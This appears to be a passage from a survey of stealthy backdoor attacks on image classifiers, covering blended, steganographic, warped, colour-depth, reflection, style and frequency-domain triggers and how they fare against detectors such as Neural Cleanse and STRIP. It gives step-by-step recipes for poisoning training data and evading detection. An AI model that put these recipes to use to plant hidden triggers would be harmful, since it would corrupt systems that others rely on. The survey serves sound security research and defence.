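The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of the faces of 1,283 people. The network had nine layers and recognised 97.83% of test faces when trained on clean data. One pattern was a cartoon of Hello Kitty, and the other was noise, with every pixel value drawn at random. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than the usual ASR.

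The attacker can use one α in training and another at test time. Poisoned images sit in a training set that somebody may look through, so a small α is safer there. A test image often goes straight to a program, so the attacker can afford a stronger pattern. These are the success rates for the random pattern:

| Poisoned images | α in training | Success at test α = 0.1 (%) | At 0.2 (%) | At 0.5 (%) |
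|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.1 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With 115 poisoned images and a training α of 0.2, the attack fails almost completely at a test α of 0.1 and almost always works at 0.5. The network seems to respond more strongly as the pattern gets stronger. Given the pattern alone, which amounts to α = 1, it always gave the target label.

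When α is the same in training and at test, a fainter trigger works less often. Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the success rate from 53.74% to 3.38% with 115 poisoned images, and from 93.15% to 44.90% with 1,154. However, if the attacker needs a faint trigger at test time, training with a faint one helps. At a test α of 0.1, the attack succeeded more often on networks trained at 0.1 than on those trained at 0.2. Perhaps a network learns to react to about the trigger strength it saw in training.

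A stronger test pattern suits systems that run unattended, but a person looking at the test images would notice it, since at α = 0.5 the picture is half noise. Chen, Liu and colleagues also blended faint glasses into training photographs and then had people wear real ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trace the use of unequal strengths back to Chen, Liu and colleagues, but use it to keep the success rate up when some triggered training images have correct labels.

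### Which pattern, and how many images?

The Hello Kitty pattern worked at a much lower α. With 115 poisoned images and a training α of only 0.02, it reached 83.00% at a test α of 0.2. The random pattern needed a training α of 0.2 to reach 53.74% at the same test strength. But at α = 0.2 the cartoon shows up like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. (The experimenters judged this by eye and did not test it on viewers.)

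Patterns that a network learns easily are not always easy for a person to see, as results from a second network suggest. Its first 37 layers came from earlier training on clean faces, and the victim retrained only the last layer. The random pattern reached 99.86% with 11 poisoned images, while the cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 92.70%. The comparison is uneven, because the random pattern had a test α of 0.5 and the cartoon 0.2. Still, the cartoon needed about a hundred times as many images, the reverse of the earlier result. How well a pattern works seems to depend a good deal on what the network's existing layers respond to.

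The 115 poisoned images make up only about 0.02% of the dataset's 600,000, but they all carry one person's name. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so the attack would leave roughly a fifth of an average-sized target class poisoned. For a person with only 100 images, it would be more than half. The training program drew 90 images of each person in every epoch, so about 18 of an average target's 90 would be poisoned. The larger class wouldn't look suspicious, since the number of images per person was already very uneven. But Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search one label at a time, so in an average-sized target class they would be searching data that is about a fifth poisoned.

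A very faint pattern can also reduce accuracy on clean images. With 1,154 Hello Kitty images, accuracy fell from 97.83% to 97.22% at a training α of 0.05, and to 95.59% at 0.02. With the random pattern, it fell from 97.72% at a training α of 0.2 to 96.91% at 0.1. This may be because the network can barely detect the pattern. The poisoned images would then look like ordinary photographs of other people with the wrong name, and fitting them would damage what the network has learned about faces.

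In recent tests, Blend was also somewhat harder to implant than BadNets. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured success rates of 99.8% for Blend and 100% for BadNets when 5% of the images were poisoned. At 0.3%, Blend fell to 94.8% and BadNets stayed at 100%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the rates at 0.3% were 73.5% for Blend and 86.7% for BadNets. By most of their measures, Blend changes the image more than BadNets does, because small changes to every pixel add up.

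### Text in the lowest bits

Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as eight bits, and the last bit is worth one brightness level. Changing 134 (10000110 in binary) to 135 (10000111) makes no difference that anyone can see. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hid a trigger in these bits:

1. Choose a text, such as "Apple" repeated 100 times, and write each letter as eight bits.
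2. Go through the image's colour values in a fixed order, replacing the last bit of each with the next bit of the text.
3. If the text is too long for the image, return to the start and continue with the second-to-last bits.
4. Give the image the target label.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The last bits of these values can hold 384 letters. A text of 500 letters fills all of them and 928 of the second-to-last bits, so no value changes by more than 3 levels.

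Longer texts are easier for the network to learn. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a 200-letter text needed 300 epochs before training settled, and a 600-letter text needed 11. The success rate rose with text length, but similarity to the original image fell.

Length probably matters so much because the network can add up tiny shifts in colour across the image, and a longer text produces many more of them. In a natural image, the last bit of a colour value is 0 about as often as 1, so forcing it to 1 or 0 raises or lowers the value by half a level on average. Forcing the second-to-last bit shifts the average by a whole level. A text of 200 letters sets the last bit of only about half of the colour values, while one of 600 letters sets the last bit of all of them and the second-to-last bit of more than half.

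In these experiments the attacker retrained a finished network, so they could choose to train for 300 epochs. An attacker who can only poison the data can't decide how long the victim trains, and the model might never learn a short text as a trigger.

Each backdoor applied to images of one source class, as in the first BadNets experiments. On German road signs, with a 500-letter hidden text, the success rates for three pairs of classes were 92.59%, 96.41% and 98.89%. Li, Xue and colleagues also ran a control in which they changed the labels but hid no text. The success rate was at most 2.05%, so the network had learned the hidden bits. Results varied more on handwritten digits. The lowest success rate was 68.22%, for 2 relabelled as 6, and the largest drop in accuracy on clean digits was from 99.5% to 96.19%.

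A direct comparison with BadNets used digits, with poisoned 4s relabelled as 7s. The poisoning rate was 10%, apparently counted within the source class. A small corner pattern reached 99.19% after 5 epochs, while the hidden text reached 98.17% after 20.

Li, Xue and colleagues measured invisibility with two formulas meant to approximate human judgement. The *Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score* (PASS) aligns two images and compares their brightness, contrast and structure block by block, with a score of 1 for identical images. *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and measures the distance between the internal features it produces for each, which is 0 if the images are identical.

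| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | PASS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, single pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 |
| BadNets, small pattern | 0.9714 | 0.0238 |
| Hidden text, 500 letters | 0.9997 | 0.00014 |

The hidden text scores as far less visible than either BadNets trigger on both formulas, but the formulas estimate only what people see. Li, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that writing into the last bits disturbs the natural distribution of those bits and leaves traces that software can detect.

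### Fitting the pattern to the network

Hello Kitty and "Apple" are arbitrary choices. An attacker might do better with a pattern computed to suit the network, because the training would then have less left to do. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, tested this idea. (The published version, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2020), reverses the first two names, so the attack appears in the literature under both.)

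They started from *universal adversarial perturbations*. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify most images. Liao, Zhong and colleagues adapted the method to push images of one source class towards one target label:

1. Train a substitute network, since the attacker may not have the victim's.
2. Start with an empty change v, and add it to an image x from the source class.
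3. Let f be the target label's score minus the source label's score for x + v. Let w be the gradient of f, the direction of pixel changes that raises f fastest.
4. If the network doesn't yet answer with the target label, add (|f| / ‖w‖²) × w to v. If f changed along a straight line, this would be the shortest step that makes the two scores equal.
5. Trim v so that no pixel changes by more than a set limit, such as 10 levels.
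6. Move to the next image, and go through the class repeatedly.

With a limit of 10 levels, the finished pattern changed an unpoisoned network's answer to the target label on only 1.6% of images. Reaching 90.76% took a limit of 40 levels, at which the pattern is easy to see. Poisoning lets the attacker keep the faint version, because the training teaches the network to respond to it.

The computed pattern was compared with a plain grid that brightens one pixel in every 2-by-2 block by 10 levels. The task was to recognise German road signs, with five pairs of source and target classes. The attacker had no access to the victim's training data and added 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8%. On average, the computed pattern succeeded on 90.61% of triggered images and the grid on 48.02%. With 4,000 poisoned images, the rates were 88.13% and 22.02%. When the attacker could use the victim's training data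 and added 6,000 images, both rates rose, to 96.58% for the computed pattern and 62.86% for the grid.

The comparison somewhat favours the computed pattern because, at the same maximum strength, it changes many more pixels than the grid, which changes only a quarter of them. In a further test, the attacker poisoned data used to update a trained network, and a computed pattern with a limit of 6 levels worked about as well as a grid with a strength of 10. Liao, Zhong and colleagues compared the visibility of these two patterns using *perceptual hashing*, which reduces an image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its main features. On average, the fingerprint of the image with the trigger matched the original's in 99.1% of the bits for the computed pattern and 99.5% for the grid. The computed pattern therefore had a lower peak strength but was no less visible by this measure.

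The computed pattern was also more fragile than the grid. When the experimenters blurred the test images slightly, the computed pattern's success rate fell by 34.6%, while the grid's hardly changed. Blurring lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only about 1%, so it would be a defence with little downside. An attacker who expected it could blur the poisoned training images too.

Li, Xue and colleagues also computed triggers, by a different route. They looked at the last hidden layer of a trained network and picked the unit with the largest weight towards the target label. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the noise to make that unit about ten times as active, and then shrank the noise while trying to keep the unit active. They tried three definitions of size:

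- *L₂* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and favours small changes spread over many pixels.
- *L₀* is the number of pixels changed, however strongly.
- *L∞* is the largest change to any single pixel.

They added the resulting trigger to randomly chosen images from any class, relabelled them and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, the L₂ trigger succeeded on more than 90% of images at every size they tried, from 1 to 10. On road signs, it passed 80% only when the size exceeded 9. The L₀ trigger passed 90% within a few epochs, whereas the L₂ trigger needed more than ten. The network learns a few strongly changed pixels more easily, but Li, Xue and colleagues note that people also spot them more easily.

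They compared their triggers with those of an older attack called Trojaning, which also computes its trigger from the network's units but doesn't try to hide it. On CIFAR-10, an L₂ trigger of size 10 had a PASS score of 0.9980, against 0.9610 for Trojaning. They report that their triggers score better in general, but on road signs the L∞ trigger scored 0.8904, very slightly worse than Trojaning's 0.8920.

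### What faintness costs

In all of these attacks, a fainter trigger is harder for the network to learn, so the attacker has to compensate. Chen, Liu and colleagues used more poisoned images or a stronger pattern at test time. Training with short hidden texts took hundreds of epochs. Liao, Zhong and colleagues needed a substitute network and some suitable images to compute the pattern.

How faint a trigger can be also depends on the images. On handwritten digits, Liao, Zhong and colleagues used a grid only one level brighter than the original, and ten poisoned images were enough to relabel 0 as 2 with a success rate of nearly 100%. These images have an almost uniformly black background, so a regular grid one level brighter is unusual there. In a photograph of a road sign, neighbouring pixels differ by much more than one level. The trigger has to stand out from the natural variation in the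 images, which is not the same as being visible to a person.

### One shared pattern and the wrong label

A faint trigger is still the same in every triggered image, so a defender who has isolated a group of images poisoned by Blend can expose the pattern by averaging them. The average is α × pattern + (1 − α) × the average original image. The faces blur together but the pattern stays sharp, which makes it easier to see than in any single image. Hidden text is even simpler to expose, because the last bits of the poisoned images are identical wherever the text is embedded.

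Defences against BadNets also still work to some extent. When Li, Xue and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their computed triggers, it flagged the true target label for all three definitions of size, although two of the networks also had one false alarm. It missed the target when the backdoor worked for only one source class, and it flagged nothing when each of the 43 road-sign labels had a backdoor with its own trigger. The attacks evaded detection in these two cases because of the choice of source and target labels, and the Neural Cleanse paper had already named both cases as weaknesses of the method.

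It is harder to judge whether faint triggers evade STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others. Li, Xue and colleagues argue that blending would destroy their faint triggers, so triggered images would behave like clean ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and STRIP did detect a cartoon trigger spread faintly over the whole image.

A faint trigger also doesn't hide the wrong label. In the face dataset, someone who looked through the pictures labelled as a target person with an average number of pictures would find that about one in five showed somebody else, however well the attacker had hidden the pattern. Liao, Zhong and colleagues also suggested that poisoned and normal images of the target class might form two clusters in the network's deeper layers. They called a defence based on this speculative, but Activation Clustering, published the same year, used that approach.

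## Can a change to the whole image replace the pattern?

Blend and the other faint triggers still add something to the picture. An attacker can instead alter what is already there, for example by bending the picture slightly or using fewer colours. The trigger is then a rule T that turns an image x into an image T(x). Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) point out in *BppAttack* that pasting a fixed pattern is a simple case of such a rule.

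A warp distorts every image by the same rule but changes different pixels in each. Shifting part of a stop sign changes the pixels along its edges, while shifting a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing. Averaging the poisoned images therefore no longer reveals one sharp pattern. Neural Cleanse is also less effective, because no single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argue that people overlook small warps because a warp only moves existing content around. People are good at noticing content that does not belong, such as added noise, stripes or a second picture. The size of the pixel changes is a poor guide to how noticeable they are. If brightness jumps from 50 to 200 at the edge of an object, shifting the picture by a quarter of a pixel can change the pixel beside the edge from 50 to 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 200 = 87.5, a difference of 37.5 levels.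 Blend at α = 0.1 never changes a pixel by more than 25.5 levels, but it leaves a faint second picture in places that should be plain.

### WaNet: bending the picture

WaNet makes its trigger as follows:

1. Lay a coarse grid of k by k points over the image. For each point, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for a horizontal shift and one for a vertical shift.
2. Divide all the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength setting s.
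3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, using smooth curves to fill in the shifts between the points. The result is a *warping field* M, which holds a shift for every pixel.
4. Trim any shift that would reach outside the image, since it would leave a black border.
5. Build the new image pixel by pixel. For each pixel, follow its shift to a position in the old image and copy the colour there. If the position falls between pixels, take a weighted average of the nearest four.

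The attacker draws the field once and uses it for every poisoned image and every attack. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, which shifts the picture by a fraction of a pixel on average. They judged the effect almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75. If either setting is too low, the attack success rate falls because the network can't distinguish the warped images from clean ones and treats them as ordinary labelling mistakes.

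A simple rotation or tilt would be easier to make but would be a poor trigger. Moving the camera produces the same changes, so clean pictures could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Why WaNet needs a noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, applying the warp and the target label to 10% of the images. The attack worked, but Neural Cleanse detected it. For the target label "airplane" on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern of a few scattered dots, whereas on a clean network it recovered a large pattern shaped roughly like an airplane. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping rather than the warp itself. One likely side effect is the slight blur from averaging neighbouring pixels, which appears whichever way the image is warped.

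They therefore added a *noise mode*. For each training image, the program now chooses at random between three treatments:

- With probability 10%, it warps the image with M and gives it the target label.
- With probability 20%, it adds a random extra shift to M at every pixel, warps the image with the result, and keeps the correct label.
- Otherwise, it leaves the image and label alone.

Because the noise-mode images are warped but correctly labeled, general signs of warping no longer predict the target label, and the network has to learn the particular field M. These images are an early form of cover sample. Networks trained this way passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets, with anomaly indices below 2.

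| Dataset | Clean images, accuracy (%) | Images warped with M, ASR (%) | Noise-mode images, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| German road signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

The last column shows that the backdoor is quite specific, since the networks still classify most images correctly when the warp is slightly wrong. The choice of field matters little. Eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different random field, had an average success rate of 99.40%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

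In the all-to-all version, the lowest success rate was 78.58%, on faces. That is about the best the attack could do there, because the network has to recognise a face's true label to give it the next one, and it classified only 78.73% of clean faces correctly.

WaNet also evaded STRIP, because blending a second picture into a warped image breaks the warp. Nguyen and Tran tested the Spectral Signatures defense on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely.

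Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls the training and delivers a finished model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists WaNet among the attacks that need outsourced training. Yet the noise mode changes only images and labels, not the loss function. An attacker who controls only the data could add a fixed set of noise-mode images to the training set, although the network would then see the same images in every epoch instead of new ones. This may be why BackdoorBox and BackdoorBench classify WaNet differently.

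### Can people see the warp?

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot the triggered images, which few earlier papers had done. They took pictures of 25 German road signs and made a triggered copy of each. After explaining to 40 people how the attack worked, they asked them to say which of the 50 pictures were genuine. They repeated the test for four older attacks, collecting 2,000 answers per attack.

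People were wrong about 28.0% of the pictures for WaNet and at most 7.7% for the older attacks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones. In the pictures they caught most often, a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. Road signs are probably a hard case for a warp, because people know what shape they should be. The participants were also looking for a warp, which an ordinary inspector would not be. Even so, "imperceptible", the word in the paper's title, is too strong for these results.

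### BppAttack: fewer colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma chose a change that leaves shapes alone. Citing earlier research on vision, they argue that people barely notice when a picture uses fewer levels of each colour. BppAttack (for "bits per pixel") cuts the usual 8 bits per colour value, which allow 256 levels, to d bits:

new value = round(old value / 255 × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × 255

The default d = 5 gives 32 levels about 8.2 apart. A value of 100 becomes 12/31 × 255, or about 98.7, and rounding changes any value by at most about 4.

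Rounding alone can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, because a gradual change of colour becomes a series of steps. BppAttack avoids this with *dithering*, a standard method in printing and graphics. After rounding each pixel, it passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels that it has not yet processed. A uniform area of value 103 becomes a fine mixture of 98.7 and 106.9, which looks like 103 from a normal distance.

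The procedure is a fixed calculation, so the attacker has no extra network to train. But according to Wang, Zhai and Ma, the change is so small that ordinary training struggles to learn it and tends to learn an imprecise version of the trigger. They instead use *contrastive* training, which works on the network's internal features as well as its answers, drawing images with the same label together and pushing images with different labels apart. They also generate adversarial examples that flip the network's answer to the target label, and use them as negative examples. The network learns not to respond to those changes, which leaves the reduced colours as the feature that marks the target label.

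The evidence for this method concerns detection more than learning. When Wang, Zhai and Ma trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, its Neural Cleanse anomaly index was above 2, the threshold for detecting a backdoor. Their own training method brought the index below 2. Because the backdoor was detectable after ordinary training, that training seems to have taught the network something about the trigger. WaNet's backdoor was also detectable after ordinary training, and both attacks solved this by training the network on additional images with changes that resemble the trigger but without the target label.

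With the full method, BppAttack succeeded on 99.91% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 99.96% of triggered road signs. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a network without the backdoor. The attack worked with d up to 6, but the success rate fell at d = 7, where rounding moves a value by at most one level.

Wang, Zhai and Ma also repeated Nguyen and Tran's test on people, again with 40 participants and 25 road signs. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both tests. SIG is an older attack that adds faint stripes, and Refool adds a reflection.

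| Attack | Nguyen and Tran's test (%) | Wang, Zhai and Ma's test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Blend | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| SIG | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Refool | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| WaNet | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| BppAttack | – | 49.4 |

The two tests gave very similar results for the attacks they share, which makes them more believable. For BppAttack, people did no better than chance.

The change should be much easier for a program to detect. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values in each colour channel, and after BppAttack they take at most 32 different levels, all of them known. Counting the levels reveals this unless someone has since resized or compressed the image. Wang, Zhai and Ma acknowledge that a check on colour depth could detect the attack.

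BppAttack requires the attacker to control training, because it computes new adversarial examples against the network as the network learns. An attacker who only supplies data cannot do this. The method made training about 19% longer.

### Reflections and sunsets

A trigger can also be visible but look like a normal part of a photograph. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used reflections in glass. Their attack, Refool, adds a second photograph to the image as if the camera had taken the picture through a window. It models three physical situations:

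- If the reflected scene is as sharp as the main one, Refool adds it at a strength between 0.05 and 0.4.
- If the reflected scene is out of focus, Refool blurs it first.
- If the glass is thick, light bounces off both of its surfaces, so Refool adds two copies a few pixels apart.

Adding a reflection resembles Blend, except that the second picture varies. Liu and colleagues selected 200 triggers from 5,000 ordinary photographs. They poisoned a training set with 200 candidates, trained a network, and counted how many test pictures the network assigned to the target label when each reflection was added. They kept the best candidates, drew others from the pool, and repeated the process. The final 200, chosen using German road signs, also worked on other datasets.

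Refool is a data-only attack, and in its original form also a clean-label one. Liu and colleagues added reflections to 20% of the images in the target class without changing the labels. Across five datasets, these images made up 0.57% to 3.27% of the training set, and the attack succeeded on 75% to 92% of triggered images. Backdoors of this type are also hard to remove. A program that removes reflections from photographs lowered the success rate on road signs only from 91.67% to 85.01%.

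In the tests on people, participants were wrong about fewer than 10% of the pictures, which does not support the idea that reflections go unnoticed. But the participants knew what to look for, and a road sign is an odd thing to photograph through a window. In a picture of a shop front, a reflection might go unnoticed. It might also occur naturally, in which case an ordinary user could set off the backdoor.

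*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a change in the style of the whole picture as the trigger. In this attack, called DFST, a triggered photograph looks as if it was taken at sunset. The attacker makes the change with CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matching pairs. CycleGAN trains one network to turn ordinary pictures into sunset pictures and another to turn them back, and penalises them if the round trip does not reproduce the original. The attacker keeps the sunset network secret and uses it to make triggered images.

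A network trained on such images may learn a shortcut. In one example, a plain purple tint set off the backdoor as well as the full sunset style did, and a detector called ABS, which stimulates individual units in the network, could reconstruct an equivalent filter. Cheng and colleagues remove such shortcuts through *detoxification*:

1. Poison the data with sunset images and train until the attack works.
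2. Compare each unit's activity on clean images and on their sunset versions, and mark the units that become much more active.
3. Train a second image-changing network to activate those units and trigger the target label, while leaving the other units and the look of the picture mostly unchanged. It finds the shortcut, such as the purple tint.
4. Apply the shortcut to clean images, give them their correct labels, and continue training on them. The network learns that a purple tint alone doesn't count.
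5. Repeat until no simple shortcut turns up or the computing budget runs out.

The shortcuts were mostly colour filters in the first two rounds and more complex by the third. Fewer units stood out after each round, especially in the early layers. Cheng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, ABS and a third detector all failed to detect the finished networks.

Before detoxification, DFST succeeded on 97.8% to 98.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 99.0% of triggered ImageNet images, but on only 85.2% and 92.0% of those given to two face-recognition networks. Each figure comes from 200 test images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high during detoxification.

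DFST requires the attacker to control training, and it takes about five hours to train CycleGAN and up to two and a half hours for detoxification. The sunset style also changes the pictures so much that clean CIFAR-10 networks with over 91% accuracy recognised only 55% to 61% of the sunset versions. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because those networks had never seen sunset pictures, but it means the trigger hides some of the content as well as adding a style.

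### Traces in the high frequencies

A program can examine a picture in a different form from the one people see. The *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes of brightness across the picture, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a coefficient that measures its strength. In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, so the coefficients shrink quickly as the frequency increases.

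Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that the triggers of the time broke this rule. The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's frequencies to the image's. A small patch has sharp edges, which need high frequencies. Blend mixes two unrelated pictures, so neighbouring pixels vary more than they would in either picture alone. Computed perturbations are often fine-grained noise. Pictures made by generative networks also have high-frequency traces, because those networks enlarge small internal images.

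To build a detector, Zeng and colleagues took clean images and altered copies of them in five general ways: white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows and faint second pictures. They converted everything with the DCT and trained a small network to separate clean from altered. A six-layer network was enough for small images, and a single layer for larger photographs of faces. The detector never saw the actual triggers in training. These are the shares of triggered images that it caught:

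| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (%) | German road signs (%) | Faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, white square | 90.50 | 92.55 | 96.94 |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 96.30 | 99.43 | 100 |
| Natural picture as a patch | 99.61 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Trojaning, square | 99.82 | 99.94 | 100 |
| Trojaning, watermark | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Computed, L₂ | 99.99 | 100 | – |
| Computed, L₀ | 100 | 99.94 | – |
| Generated facial features | – | – | 100 |

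The average detection rate is 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, the visible white square was the hardest trigger to detect, while the computed triggers that Li, Xue and colleagues designed to be invisible were among the easiest. The same kind of detector did much worse on raw pixels, catching 1.38% of the white squares and none of the L₀ triggers on CIFAR-10.

These figures understate the problem of false alarms. Half of the test images were clean, so the detector's overall accuracy implies that it flagged about 2% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, 1% on faces and 12% on road signs. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the 39,209 road-sign images in the training set, the detector would flag about 1,960 poisoned images and 4,500 clean ones.

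A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and used on road signs flagged over 60% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning it with 100 clean road signs and 100 altered copies cut that to about 17%, but detection of Blend fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. A defender therefore needs clean images that resemble the ones being checked.

All of these triggers paste or add something. Zeng and colleagues did not test WaNet, Refool or DFST, and their explanation does not apply to all whole-image changes. WaNet's resampling averages neighbouring pixels, which should, if anything, weaken high frequencies. But BppAttack's dithering adds fine-grained variation between neighbouring pixels, so it may well leave the kind of trace the detector responds to.

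### A smooth trigger in answer

Zeng and colleagues also designed a trigger without high frequencies. Blurring existing patches and photographs did not work well. On CIFAR-10, these blurred triggers had an average success rate of 75.54%, and benign accuracy fell from 85.50% to 76.29%. Zeng and colleagues computed a pattern instead. As in the attack by Liao, Zhong and colleagues, the program goes through the images and adds up the pixel changes that push each one towards the target label, but it first removes the high frequencies from each change with a smoothing filter. After each pass, it adds the pattern to a sample of the images, finds the wrong label the network gives most often, and makes that the new target label.

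With this method, the attacker uses the label that the pattern already tends to produce, but can't choose the target label freely. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the smooth trigger succeeded on 97.25% of CIFAR-10 images, and benign accuracy was 84.54%. Dunnett and colleagues classify the attack as data-only, although the attacker also needs a substitute network to compute the pattern.

A defender who knows that smooth triggers exist can prepare for them by fine-tuning the detector on examples. On road signs, the original detector caught only 55.31% of images with the smooth trigger. After Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it, it caught 85.53%, and rejecting the flagged images cut the attack success rate from 97.86% to 13.27%. The CIFAR-10 detector, fine-tuned in the same way, also caught 89.37% of images with blurred triggers it had not been trained on.

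The smooth trigger may also be detectable during training, because the model learns it faster than the classification task. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate reached about 95% after one epoch, when accuracy on the training data was still below 30%. The defense Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this difference in speed.

### Changing the frequencies directly

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, place the trigger in the DCT coefficients. Their attack, FTrojan, works as follows:

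1. Separate the picture's brightness from its colour, which takes up two channels called U and V. People are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness.
2. Divide the U and V channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
3. Change one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient by a fixed amount, 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. Reverse the DCT and convert the picture back to normal colours.

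FTrojan is a data-only attack. With 5% of the training images poisoned, its success rate on triggered images ranged from 99.25% to 99.97% across five datasets, although the paper's text gives a lower average of 98.78%. Benign accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was high even with only 0.1% of the training images poisoned. The reported similarity scores imply a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel on CIFAR-10.

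The attack worked much less well at low frequencies, succeeding on only 13.72% of images at one such position on CIFAR-10. Natural pictures already have large and varied coefficients there, so a fixed change is probably hard to distinguish from them. Zeng and colleagues used low frequencies successfully by computing a pattern to suit the network.

FTrojan changes an image's frequencies, but its trigger is more like Blend's than WaNet's. Changing a frequency coefficient by a fixed amount adds the same wave to every image, and Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can calculate the pattern once and add it directly to the pixels. A defender who isolates the poisoned images could therefore expose the pattern by averaging them, as with Blend.

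Finding those images is harder. STRIP missed 77.40% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly rejected 10.95% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues also applied three general outlier-detection methods to the images' frequencies. Only 5% to 6% of the images they ranked as most unusual had the trigger, about what picking at random would find when 5% of the set is poisoned. But none of these methods was trained on altered images, as Zeng and colleagues' detector was. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) describes FTrojan's trigger as still visible in the frequency domain.

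Removing the high frequencies is another option. Wang and colleagues smoothed the training images with a 3-by-3 filter, which cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 26.38% but lowered benign accuracy by 17.40 points. A more sophisticated noise-removal program brought the success rate below 20% on both CIFAR-10 and road signs and lowered benign accuracy by about 5 points. Wang and colleagues count that loss as a failure of the defence, but an owner with good reason to suspect the data might accept it. Abbasi and colleagues see a general trade-off, in which a trigger that is better hidden from the eye is often less likely to survive heavy processing of the image.

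Later attacks choose their frequencies more carefully. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) selects the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for both the frequencies and the size of the changes, and penalizes the distance between the clean and triggered images' DCT coefficients. This penalty also limits how much the pixels change, because the DCT preserves distances between images.

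## Can every image carry a different trigger?

FTrojan spreads its trigger over the whole picture, but it adds the same pattern to every image, as BadNets does with its square. A shared trigger helps a defender because what they learn from one image applies to all the others. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that one triggered image is enough to repair a BadNets model. The defender copies the square from that image and retrains the network with it, as in the repair based on Neural Cleanse.

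Many detectors also depend on the same trigger working on any image. Neural Cleanse searches for one small patch that sends all clean images to the same label, and STRIP checks whether an image keeps its label after blending with others. SentiNet cuts out the region that most influences the network's prediction and pastes it onto clean images to see if their labels change. If a trigger has no effect outside its own image, none of these tests should find it.

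*Sample-specific triggers* differ from one input to the next, but they are not necessarily *exclusive*. An exclusive trigger works only on its own image, whereas a non-exclusive one still works when a defender copies it to another image.

### Random patches

Random Backdoor, the simplest attack by Salem and colleagues, stays close to BadNets. For each poisoned image, the attacker fills a small square with new random pixel values and places it at one of four positions. The attacker only needs to change the training data. The attack success rate was 100% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and faces, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by less than two percentage points.

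The network presumably learns to predict the target label when a block of noise appears in one of those positions. To use several target labels at once, the attacker reserves a different region of the image for each label.

Random patterns take no account of what the network finds easy to learn. Salem and colleagues therefore built a *Backdoor Generating Network* (BaN), which turns a list of random numbers into a trigger. The attacker trains it together with the classifier:

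1. Measure the classifier's loss on a batch of clean images.
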